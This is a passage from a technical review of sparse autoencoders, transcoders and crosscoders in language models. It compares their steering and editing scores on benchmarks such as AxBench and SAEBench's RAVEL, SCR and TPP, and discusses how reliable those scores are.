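The descriptions may explain part of this weak link between interpretability and steering scores. A poor description makes the latent's activity harder to predict and gives the steering judge the wrong concept to look for. Both scores would then fall, even if interpretability had no effect on steering.

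The link depended strongly on sparsity. τ was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at L0s of 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Within a single SAE, selecting for interpretability mostly didn't help. Using only the most interpretable tenth of latents lowered the steering score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen.

After selection with the confidence rule, τ fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the latents that steer best. That is plausible, but the 95% confidence intervals before and after selection overlap (0.16 to 0.42 and −0.06 to 0.22), and noise from the small groups could weaken any correlation. The preprint of the study, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025),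 instead reports the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, with a τ of −0.07.

### Gains from selection and gains from the training loss

Before selection, the best and worst of the five SAE types differed by 0.025 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.062 on Qwen and 0.061 on Gemma-2-9B. Selecting latents by confidence raised the average score by 0.195, 0.228 and 0.147 respectively, which is two to eight times the difference between SAE types. Even if half of that gain were an artefact of how Wang and colleagues chose the groups, selection would still affect the score at least as much as the type of SAE.

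The corresponding gain from a different training loss is unknown. AxBench and the follow-up studies by Arad, Jørgensen and Wang and their colleagues include no nested dictionaries, end-to-end dictionaries or transcoders. Researchers have compared training losses on steering sentiment and truthfulness, but with other scores. Nothing in AxBench's steering test rules these dictionaries out. It only requires a direction to add to the residual stream, and their decoders provide one. (A transcoder's directions describe an MLP's output, which the model adds to the residual stream anyway.)

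A loss that takes the model's output into account might reduce the need to select latents. Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE, which uses the output only to choose its active latents, steered more strongly on average than a TopK SAE, mainly because fewer of its latents had no effect rather than because its best ones were stronger. If AxBench showed the same pattern, such a dictionary would outperform a TopK SAE when latents were chosen at random, but it would lose much of that advantage if researchers selected the best latents from each.

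Nested training could also help by reducing the overlap between decoder directions, which may affect how easily they steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the number and closeness of a latent's neighbours partly predict how strongly one must push it to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in magnitude and weakened in deep layers. With BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, these measures predicted whether a latent could steer at all, but not how strong a push it needed. Khan and colleagues link this limit to how the SAEs were trained, so the relation might change again in a nested dictionary.

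## Transcoders and steering at equal output change

Transcoders appear to have no published scores on RAVEL, SCR, TPP or AxBench. The closest substitute is a steering experiment in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), which compares eight kinds of dictionary on eight language models. Steering worked slightly better with transcoders than with ordinary SAEs, and better with end-to-end SAEs than with either. The experiment doesn't measure whether the edits left other attributes unchanged, so it doesn't contradict the low disentanglement scores of end-to-end SAEs.

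### Why swapping transcoder latents may change so little

If r is the residual stream just before an MLP and u is the MLP's input (a rescaled r), the stream afterwards is

h = r + MLP(u)

*Weight Patching* (2026) writes each layer's MLP update in this form. For SAEBench's RAVEL test, Karvonen and colleagues encode h, swap latents, decode the result and put it back in place of h, so a swap can change anything that earlier layers wrote. A transcoder's latents cover only the second term. The usual edit, as described in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), changes the code from z to z′ and adds the decoded difference to the MLP's output:

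h′ = r + MLP(u) + W_dec(z′ − z)

The first term, r, still comes from the base input. Suppose that at the last token of "Paris", earlier layers have added 3 to the model's score for "Europe" and the current MLP adds 1 more. For "Tokyo", the earlier layers add 3 to "Asia" and the MLP adds 1. Swapping in Tokyo's whole residual stream gives 4 for Asia and 0 for Europe. Swapping in Tokyo's value for every latent of a perfect transcoder gives 3 for Europe and 1 for Asia, so the answer is still Europe.

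Nobody seems to have run this test, so the RAVEL scores described here are inferred. The cause score would probably be low and the isolate score high, so the disentangle score would be near 0.5 however well the latents separate country from language. A transcoder would score better at a layer where the MLP itself retrieves the attribute. SCR and TPP would have a similar problem if the probe takes the residual stream as input, because deleting a transcoder's latents can't remove what earlier layers added to it.

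Paulo and colleagues suggest converting a skip transcoder into a residual-stream one. This gives it the right output, but r then passes through the linear path, which no latent controls. A fairer test would compare the transcoder with an SAE trained on the same MLP's outputs, because both could change only that MLP's contribution. Copying the MLP's entire output from the source would show how much any such edit could achieve.

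Steering is less restricted because the researcher chooses the strength. In the example, Paris starts with 4 for Europe, and adding Tokyo's latents at five times their normal value gives 5 for Asia. The drawback is that the latents take values that the source never produced.

### Latents that write to several layers

A cross-layer transcoder should reduce the problem. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP there and for every later MLP. The prediction for the MLP at layer ℓ sums the contributions of all latents up to that layer:

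ô(ℓ) = Σ W(s→ℓ) z(s), over all layers s ≤ ℓ

Training minimises the squared error over all the MLPs together, plus a sparsity penalty. If a country latent at layer 5 writes to the MLPs in layers 5 to 12, one swap changes eight contributions. The attention outputs and everything written before layer 5 would still come from Paris.

A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations at several layers. If those activations are the residual stream, a swap can change everything at each of those layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use a restricted version in which each latent reads from a single layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, so it can't use later activations to encode earlier ones. They train multi-layer dictionaries because a model may spread one feature over several layers, in which case a single-layer dictionary would capture only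 part of it.

Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders for five Gemma 3 models, transcoders for every layer of each, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. McDougall and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, damage to the model's predictions, how often latents fire, automated interpretability, and graphs of how latents influence one another. They ran no attribute edits or steering tests, and they list the comparison of SAE steering with steering vectors as an open problem. Their release could be used to compare steering with transcoders and SAEs, though, because it contains transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for the same layers at the same widths and target L0 values.

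### Interpretability, reconstruction and absorption

Paulo and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 8 billion tokens per model. A language model described each latent from texts that activate it, and a judge used the description in two tests. In detection, the judge predicts which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activate the latent. The results below are for an L0 of 32, and a dash marks a dictionary type they didn't train.

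| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M: detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M: increase in prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Gemma-2-2B: fuzzing | 80.5% | – | 84.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B: detection | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B: increase in prediction loss | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, most of the gain in interpretability came from changing the target, since the plain transcoder already showed most of it. The lower damage to predictions came from the skip path, since the plain transcoder did more damage than the SAE. The gap on Gemma may be exaggerated because the SAEs there may have trained badly. They explained only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's outputs, compared with at least 58% on Pythia-160M and Llama-3.2-1B.

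Paulo and colleagues used SAEBench to test reconstruction, sparse probing and absorption. In sparse probing, skip transcoders beat SAEs at five of the six layers on Pythia-160M, but SAEs did better at all three Gemma layers where both were scored. Absorption was lower for skip transcoders at only 7 of 18 layers across the three models, and the results were very noisy. At the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the SAE's absorption score was 81% and the skip transcoder's was 5%, while at layer 14 the scores were 0.1% and 52%. Paulo and colleagues had not expected skip transcoders to reduce absorption, because predicting an MLP's output doesn't remove the incentive for a specific latent to fire in place of a general one. They suggest adding a nested loss to both kinds of dictionary.

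### Recovering known neurons

None of these tests shows whether a transcoder finds directions that the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made this measurable by using children's stories to train a small language model in which exactly eight neurons in each MLP are active for each token. Each neuron has a value vector, the direction it adds to the residual stream when it fires, so the MLP's output for each token is a sum of eight known vectors out of 8,192.

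They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these MLPs, both with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8. They then matched each value vector to its most similar decoder direction and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, where 1 is perfect recovery. The transcoder also scored higher with BatchTopK, with a nested loss and with the wrong number of active latents. At an L0 of 4, for instance, the transcoder scored 0.661 and the SAE 0.378.

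This is a clean test of the training target because width, sparsity and data were the same. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reconstruct outputs well with convenient directions that don't match the real ones, while a transcoder also has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour. They note that the SAE's decoder could have represented the true vectors exactly. The obstacle may have been its encoder, which has to identify the eight neurons that fired from the 256 numbers in the MLP's output. There may be no linear function of those numbers that can do this. The transcoder receives the MLP's input, for which such a function exists by construction.

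Better recovery of neurons should help a researcher who wants to switch off one unit of a model's computation. It is weaker evidence that a dictionary will score well on RAVEL, because a model can store a city's country across many neurons or use one neuron for both country and language.

### A transcoder trained to limit side effects

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, come closest to measuring an isolate score for a transcoder. They replaced one MLP with a transcoder and trained it on three losses together. The first trains for the target behaviour under steering, the second for keeping the model's usual answers to harmful requests under the same steering, and the third for keeping the model's usual output without steering. They then froze the transcoder and fitted ordinary steering methods to it.

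The target was a preference for accepting correction, and the side effect was compliance with harmful requests. With one steering method on Gemma-3-4B, compliance rose from 11% without steering to 42% in the original model, but only to 14% in the model with the transcoder. The target scores were almost identical, at 79.7% and 79.6%. On Gemma-3-12B, the transcoder reduced compliance under steering from 35% to 13% and raised the target score.

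These comparisons are between the specially trained transcoder and the original MLP, so they don't show whether an ordinary transcoder would also reduce side effects. Steering may also have been weaker with the transcoder. The 4B model with the transcoder scored 78.5% on the target before steering, so steering added only 1.1 points, compared with 2.6 in the original model. In the 12B model, steering added 5.9 points with the transcoder and 8.9 without it. Yu and colleagues used edits of the same nominal size, but these may not have changed the models' outputs equally.

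### Setting the strength by output change

Any comparison of steering methods has to account for steering strength, because increasing it usually increases both the intended change and the unintended ones. The same multiplier can also correspond to different strengths in different dictionaries, because some losses, such as the purely end-to-end one, can produce much smaller latent values than others.

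Kaneko and colleagues fix the amount by which steering changes the model's next-token predictions. For a dictionary steered at strength α, they compute

D(α) = average KL(p₀, p_α)

where p₀ is the next-token distribution with the dictionary inserted but no steering, and p_α is the distribution with steering. They try a range of strengths on fixed texts and choose α so that D is 0.05 nats per token. For a choice between two equally likely words, a change of this size moves the probabilities to about 65% and 35%. If D is 0.02 at α = 1 and 0.08 at α = 2, they interpolate on a logarithmic scale and use α = 1.41.

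AxBench instead uses the steering strength that gives each concept its best score, which measures how well a method can steer. Matching the KL divergence measures how much of the intended effect a method produces for a given change in output. The methods ranked the same at 0.01 and 0.10 nats.

### Eight kinds of dictionary on eight models

Kaneko and colleagues rebuilt all the methods in one codebase and trained them on the same billion tokens, with five random seeds each. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Besides the dictionaries already described, they tested their own sparse-to-sparse method and a version with one encoder shared by all layers, which did worst almost everywhere.

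The sparse-to-sparse method trains the latents at each layer to predict those at the next. It first learns to predict the next layer's activation with 64 active latents. A second phase reduces the number to 32 and minimises

‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖²

Here z(t+1) is the next layer's actual sparse code, and ẑ(t+1) is the code obtained by encoding the predicted activation. The last layer trains on KL divergence from the model's output, and training proceeds backwards from there. This second phase passes information about the output to earlier layers without running the language model in every training step. On Gemma-2-2B, training took 12 hours, compared with 8 for an SAE and 50 for an end-to-end SAE.

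A classifier rates 50-token continuations steered toward positive and toward negative sentiment. The sentiment shift is the average size of the two changes in the probability of positive sentiment. For example, if steering moves the probability from 0.55 to 0.74 in one direction and to 0.36 in the other, the sentiment shift is 0.19. The truthfulness gain is the improvement in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The last column for each model gives the KL divergence caused by replacing one layer's activation without steering, averaged over layers (lower is better).

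| Dictionary | GPT-2 Large: sentiment | Truthfulness | Unsteered KL | Gemma-2-2B: sentiment | Truthfulness | Unsteered KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.088 | 0.161 | 0.331 | 0.083 |
| Transcoder | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.075 | 0.167 | 0.374 | 0.070 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.067 | 0.181 | 0.434 | 0.062 |
| Crosscoder | 0.178 | 0.412 | 0.060 | 0.185 | 0.455 | 0.057 |
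| End-to-end SAE | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.049 | 0.193 | 0.471 | 0.046 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.046 | 0.213 | 0.550 | 0.041 |

The transcoder's small lead over the SAE isn't good evidence that its training target improves steering, because changing only the SAE's sparsity rule improved steering more than changing the target did. On GPT-2 Large, a TopK SAE scored 0.162 for sentiment and 0.352 for truthfulness, better than the transcoder on both. It also did better on both on the two smaller GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M.

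The end-to-end SAE's lead is more convincing because that SAE also beat the TopK SAE on all four of these models, by 0.012 to 0.029 for sentiment. Kaneko and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour the end-to-end SAE, which is the main competitor to their own method.

Their method had the best score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, but its loss doesn't explain the whole gain. Its sentiment score on GPT-2 Large fell from 0.197 to 0.171 with 64 active latents in both phases, and to 0.164 with 32 in both, almost the same as the TopK SAE's. The new loss worked much better when combined with reducing the number of active latents.

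In the table, the truthfulness gain rises steadily as the unsteered KL divergence falls. Kaneko and colleagues attribute the differences to steering efficiency rather than reconstruction quality, because every method starts from its own unsteered output. But a model already distorted by the dictionaries may respond differently to the same steering. With transcoders at every layer of GPT-2 Large, the unsteered output differed from the original model's by 0.137 nats, nearly three times the change allowed for steering. With the sparse-to-sparse method, it differed by 0.083 nats.

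It is also not entirely clear what the transcoder in this experiment computes. Its prediction replaces the whole residual stream after a layer, not just one MLP's output, so the obstacle to patching mostly disappears. However, the encoder reads only one token's activation. If such predictions replaced the stream at every layer, no information could pass between tokens and the model's predictions should collapse. But perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose by only 12%, so the set-up must preserve information from other tokens in some way that Kaneko and colleagues do not describe.

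### The size of the truthfulness gains

The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large. The questions come from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and the model's answer is the candidate it assigns the highest probability. If the end-to-end SAE's gain of 0.471 on Gemma-2-2B is a difference in accuracy, it equals 47 percentage points, or about 77 of the 163 test questions. Models of this size usually answer about a quarter correctly, so steering would have raised accuracy to roughly 70%.

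The figure could instead be a proportional improvement, which would mean a rise from 25% to about 37%. Kaneko and colleagues define it as the improvement "relative to" the unsteered model. This could mean either, but a difference in accuracy is the more natural reading. They report no absolute accuracies that would show which is correct.

Even a gain of 47 points might not show that the model became more truthful in general. The steering vector comes from the difference between correct and incorrect answers to other TruthfulQA questions. If correct answers tend to be more cautious or to deny the question's premise, the vector could push the model toward that style. The small test set also makes it harder to rank methods with similar scores. The transcoder's lead over the SAE on Gemma-2-2B is about seven questions, and all five seeds used the same test questions. The end-to-end SAE's lead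 is about 23 questions.

### How entangled latents can still steer

The steering edit itself suggests how end-to-end SAEs can do well here and yet score lower on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption in Karvonen's comparison. Kaneko and colleagues do not select a few latents. They compute the mean value of every latent on positive examples, subtract its mean on negative examples, and add a multiple of the resulting list v to the code:

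ĥ′ = W_dec(z + αv) + b_dec = ĥ + αW_dec v

Because the decoder is linear, W_dec v is the mean reconstruction of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, so the edit is a difference-in-means edit computed on the dictionary's output. An SAE that reconstructed perfectly would give the ordinary difference-in-means direction, even if its latents mixed concepts badly. Kaneko and colleagues didn't test that direction, so their results don't show whether the dictionaries improve on it.

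In Geiger and colleagues' small network with inputs p and q, entanglement can cancel out. With the dictionary that has one latent for p alone, one for q alone and one for both together, no fixed choice of latents could transfer p for every pair of inputs. But averaging the latents over the two inputs with p = 1 and subtracting their average over the two with p = 0 gives v = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which decodes to (0.94, 0.34), exactly the direction for p. RAVEL's mask has to swap each latent toward its value on the source, while the steering vector can use negative weights to remove the unwanted part.

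A steering score that measures only p can also fail to detect entanglement that does not cancel. The end-to-end dictionary with a single latent for both p and q gives the direction (0.30, 0.64), which raises p and q equally. The score counts this as successful steering, but the isolate score of Huang and colleagues would fall.

Matching the KL divergence gives only limited protection against such errors. If two edits have the same KL divergence and one changes sentiment more, that edit may change everything else less. But the KL divergence is averaged over ordinary text, where very few tokens depend on, say, the language spoken in Paris, so an edit could ruin that answer while barely raising the average. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that equal KL divergence doesn't mean equally specific edits.

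Another of their measurements fits this explanation. Setting an end-to-end SAE's most active latents to zero on Gemma-2-2B raised the KL divergence by 0.205, about twice as much as doing the same with the ordinary SAE. Each of these latents evidently has a large effect on the output, which is useful for steering, but a latent can have a large effect because it combines several attributes.

The two sets of experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Sentiment affects the choice of many words, while a city's country affects only a few tokens, so an output-based loss rewards preserving sentiment more. Kaneko and colleagues steer at every layer, which might help dictionaries that are weak at any single one, whereas SAEBench edits one token at one layer. They also rebuilt the end-to-end SAE and trained it differently from Karvonen's. They included no nested dictionaries, so the loss with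 the best RAVEL results at low L0 has no score in this steering test. Running RAVEL on their dictionaries would separate these explanations, as would steering a city's country at 0.05 nats and checking whether the model still gives the city's original language.

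## How far the scores can be trusted

Of the three editing scores, only RAVEL's disentangle score is steady enough to compare similar dictionaries, but nobody has yet checked it on data with known features. SCR and TPP can fall as a dictionary improves. Most of the evidence comes from a May 2026 audit of SAEBench by Chanin, one of the benchmark's authors. By the audit's standards, few of the published score differences between training objectives are clearly larger than the noise.

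### Five evaluations of one dictionary

Chanin ran each SAEBench evaluation five times on the same public Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, using a new random seed each time. All the variation in the scores therefore comes from the evaluation rather than the SAE.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
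| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL isolate | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher evaluates two dictionaries once each. If repeated evaluations of one dictionary have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single evaluations has a standard deviation of s√2. With s known exactly, two equally good dictionaries would differ by less than 1.96 × s√2 in 95% of comparisons. Five evaluations give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin uses the larger multiplier 2.776, from the t distribution:

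smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For SCR with 10 latents, this is 3.93 × 0.008, or 0.031. (The audit lists four of these thresholds. The ones for RAVEL isolate and for SCR and TPP with 20 latents apply the same formula to its standard deviations.)

Karvonen and colleagues focus on TPP scores with 20 deleted latents in SAEBench. At that setting, the TPP threshold is larger than this SAE's score, so a second dictionary would have to score more than twice as high before a single evaluation of each could show that it was better.

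RAVEL's disentangle score varies much less between runs than the cause and isolate scores it averages. Its standard deviation is 0.001, but would be about 0.013 if those two scores varied independently. They must therefore move in opposite directions by almost equal amounts, probably because some runs learn a mask that swaps a little more, which raises the cause score and lowers the isolate score. A claim that one loss improves the cause score while another improves the isolate score needs a large gap or repeated evaluations to support it. Chanin recommends reporting the disentangle score and advises against relying on the other two.

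The threshold of 0.004 isn't universal. On the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, the disentangle score had a standard deviation of 0.003, which gives a threshold of 0.012. Averaging several evaluations lowers the threshold, to 2.27s with three per dictionary and 1.46s with five. (The audit's text gives about 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't match its own formula.)

### Variation between training runs

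Two runs with the same training loss but different random seeds produce different dictionaries, so a difference between two particular dictionaries doesn't show that one loss is better than another, even if repeated evaluations confirm the difference.

To measure this, Chanin trained four variants of a nested SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each. The variants drew one, two, three or four prefix sizes at random for each training step, in addition to the full width. Chanin scored each SAE at nine snapshots after an initial warm-up and split the variance of each score into variance between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run.

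| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot | Different winners across three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% | 1 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% | 2 |
| RAVEL isolate | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1 |
| RAVEL cause | 2% | 17% | 81% | 3 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% | 3 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15% | 68% | 17% | 2 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5% | 15% | 80% | 3 |

In simulations with pure noise, the variants explained more than 20% of the variance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. RAVEL disentangle is one of seven scores out of 34 that exceed 20%, so Chanin concludes that it carries a small but real signal.

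The simulation overstates the evidence for that signal because it treats the nine snapshots of a run as independent, although they share the same starting weights. If only the twelve runs count as independent, a standard analysis of variance on the published shares gives an F value of about 2.9 for RAVEL disentangle, below the 4.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. The ranking of the variants also differed between seeds, with an average rank correlation of only 0.20.

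On RAVEL cause, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. That would happen by chance in 38% of cases, so the 2% of variance that the variants explain is more informative. A researcher who trained each variant once would still have found a best one, but which one would have depended on the seed.

The test is hard because these variants are nested and very similar. Larger changes are easier to detect, but disentangle scores also vary between training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.005 in the experiments of Vafaii and colleagues. By the same formula, two methods trained once each would need to differ by about 0.008 to 0.020 for the difference to be detectable, two to five times the threshold for evaluation noise alone.

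### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four more SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were flat BatchTopK SAEs and two were nested, with one of each type at an L0 of 50 and one at 100. Longer training should improve a dictionary, so a good score should improve too. Squared error, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentangle score improved in all four SAEs, but RAVEL's cause and isolate scores barely changed.

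SCR and TPP often fell. The table shows the change per billion training tokens for the two SAEs with an L0 of 50.

| Latents deleted | SCR, flat | SCR, nested | TPP, flat | TPP, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.010 | +0.025 |
| 20 | −0.065 | +0.008 | −0.017 | +0.002 |
| 50 | −0.077 | −0.025 | −0.048 | −0.021 |
| 500 | −0.038 | −0.066 | −0.030 | −0.026 |

With 500 deleted latents, both scores fell in all four SAEs. With 10 deleted latents, the setting that Chanin treats as standard, SCR fell in the two flat SAEs but not in the two nested ones.

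The nested SAE's advantage on SCR therefore depends on how long the dictionaries train. These slopes imply that over the 1.4 billion tokens after the warm-up, the flat SAE's SCR score with 10 latents fell by about 0.09, while the nested SAE's rose by less than 0.01. The gap between them grew by about 0.1, three times the smallest reliable difference.

Chanin treats the decline as a fault in the score, but it could partly reflect a real fault in flat dictionaries. If their general latents stop firing on more and more cases during training because specific latents cover them instead, deleting a few latents would remove less of an unwanted cue. Nested dictionaries are less prone to this absorption, which would explain why their scores held up.

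Results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) count against that explanation, because SCR scores fell along with absorption. In one type of SAE, as randomly chosen training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens, absorption fell from 0.109 to 0.050 and SCR with 20 latents fell from 0.120 to −0.154. In another, absorption fell from 0.157 to 0.076 and SCR from 0.046 to −0.386. RAVEL disentangle stayed at about 0.49, the score of an edit that does nothing, so it couldn't distinguish these SAEs either.

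RAVEL may not work properly on models other than Gemma-2-2B. Chanin notes that SAEBench's RAVEL entities and prompts are fixed for that model, which could explain why every Qwen dictionary in Wang and colleagues' steering study scored almost exactly 0.5.

The training curves are weaker evidence on whether nesting improves RAVEL scores. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter of each SAE's score around its own training curve. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error and 2.6 for RAVEL disentangle, but only 1.0 for the cause score and 0.7 for the isolate score. The disentangle score can distinguish at least some of these SAEs. But the SAEs differed in L0 as well as nesting, and the audit shows their RAVEL curves only as graphs, so the ratio of 2.6 can't be attributed to nesting.

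### Dictionaries with known features

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which are built from known features and designed for testing SAEs. The data have 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 are active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is.

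Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five types at seven levels of L0. Two measures show how well each SAE recovered the true features. The first pairs each decoder direction with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities. The second is an F1 score for how accurately each latent fires when its feature is present. The table shows the rank correlations of SCR and TPP with these measures.

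| Score | With true directions | With true firing |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 latents | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 100 latents | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |

SCR works reasonably well here when it deletes few latents. Even then, it ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a dictionary with exactly the right directions and activation values.

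The fixed number of deletions may explain this. A perfect dictionary needs only one latent for an unwanted cue, so deleting ten removes nine others, some of which may carry information the test should preserve. A worse dictionary that spreads the cue over ten latents loses nothing else. Deleting 500 latents penalizes a good dictionary even more. The same effect could make scores fall during training, although Chanin doesn't test this.

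The results for 500 latents probably make SCR look worse than it is, because 500 latents are 12% of the dictionary on the synthetic data, compared with less than 1% of a dictionary with 65,000 latents.

TPP does worse at the standard setting. Its scores have almost no relation to the quality of the directions, and SAEs with more accurate latents tend to score lower. The scores correlate better with the quality of the directions when the test concerns rarer features that the SAEs are too small to represent properly. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to the way latents mix features.

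Part of the evidence against SCR is weaker. On three altered versions of the data, its rank correlation with the true directions among trained SAEs was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be noise, but each correlation is based on only five SAEs, so it could vary greatly by chance.

This test can't be run on RAVEL, which needs a language model to process the edited activation and answer a question about Paris. The synthetic activations come from a formula, so there are no later layers to process them. The disentangle score passed the other tests but has therefore not been validated directly.

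Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. There appears to be no published reply to the audit. Since the audit, Vafaii and colleagues, who include Chanin, have used sparse probing and RAVEL for their dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still measures SCR and TPP with 2 to 100 deleted latents.

### Nested dictionaries on synthetic data

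The same synthetic data provide evidence for nesting that doesn't depend on SCR, TPP or RAVEL. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that nested SAEs recovered directions and detected features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. The nested SAEs' F1 score peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes. Flat BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs did worse at both tasks, with results similar to each other. The researchers trained five SAEs with different seeds at each L0, and for most types the variation between seeds was too small to see on their graphs.

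However, the nested loss was designed to handle hierarchies like the ones in these data. The ranking held when the researchers made the hierarchies deeper or changed how strongly features were correlated, but these tests don't show whether it holds without a hierarchy.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic features that fire independently. When some features were much more common than others, nested, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each recovered 7–9% of the features, while TopK SAEs recovered 43%. Nesting shifted recovery slightly toward features of medium frequency but gave no overall advantage. The two datasets also differ in size and in how tightly they pack their features, so the lack of hierarchy may not be the only reason. Even so, the results fit the view that nesting helps mainly by reducing absorption between general and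 specific features.

### RAVEL with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also raise a problem for RAVEL. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with versions whose weights were partly random. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the main RAVEL comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72.

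This doesn't mean that random directions are as good as learned ones. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, up to 36% of a direction's squared length can still come from training. RAVEL also trains one mask value for each of about 74,000 latents on Gemma, which may let it combine many imperfect directions into a good edit.

RAVEL detects some badly damaged dictionaries. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a working SAE, its RAVEL score collapsed, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Its sparse probing and automated interpretability scores didn't change because those metrics use only the encoder. But shuffling also ruins the reconstruction, whereas the restricted SAEs still reconstruct fairly well. A high RAVEL score is therefore good evidence that a researcher can use the dictionary for edits, but weak evidence that individual latents match the model's concepts.

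### Recovered directions and causal effects

Even a latent with exactly the right direction may be useless for some edits. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to store 32 features in 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs on the network's activations, each with 128 latents: a good one with 4 active latents and a worse one with 13. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

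The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. Deleting such a latent has no effect because its value is already zero. In the worse SAE, this happened for 3 of 18 recovered features. (The abstract's figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts the best match for every feature. Only one of those 17 inactive matches had a cosine similarity above 0.90.)

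This happened in the good SAE because the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. Suppose feature A is stored as (1, 0) and feature B as (−1, 0). A latent with direction (1, 0) matches both perfectly if the sign is ignored. It fires for A, but its value can't be negative, so it stays at zero for B. Deleting it therefore can't remove B, and swapping its value between inputs can't transfer B. A researcher can still steer toward B by subtracting the latent's direction, and in Bal's network this was highly specific.

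The audit's measure of true directions also ignores signs, but it counts each latent for only one feature, so a single latent can't count for both A and B. The synthetic features also have nearly perpendicular directions, so opposite pairs should be rare.

It is unclear how common the problem is in language models. Bal tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small and lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching latents never fired.

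Researchers often look for latents whose activity goes along with a behaviour and then edit those latents to change the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that, without strong assumptions about the model, activations and outputs from ordinary text can't determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation outside its usual range of variation. For example, suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the model uses only the second. A probe can predict the output perfectly from the first, but changing the first has no effect.

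They instead estimate the effect with a gradient:

estimated effect = average of Δ · g

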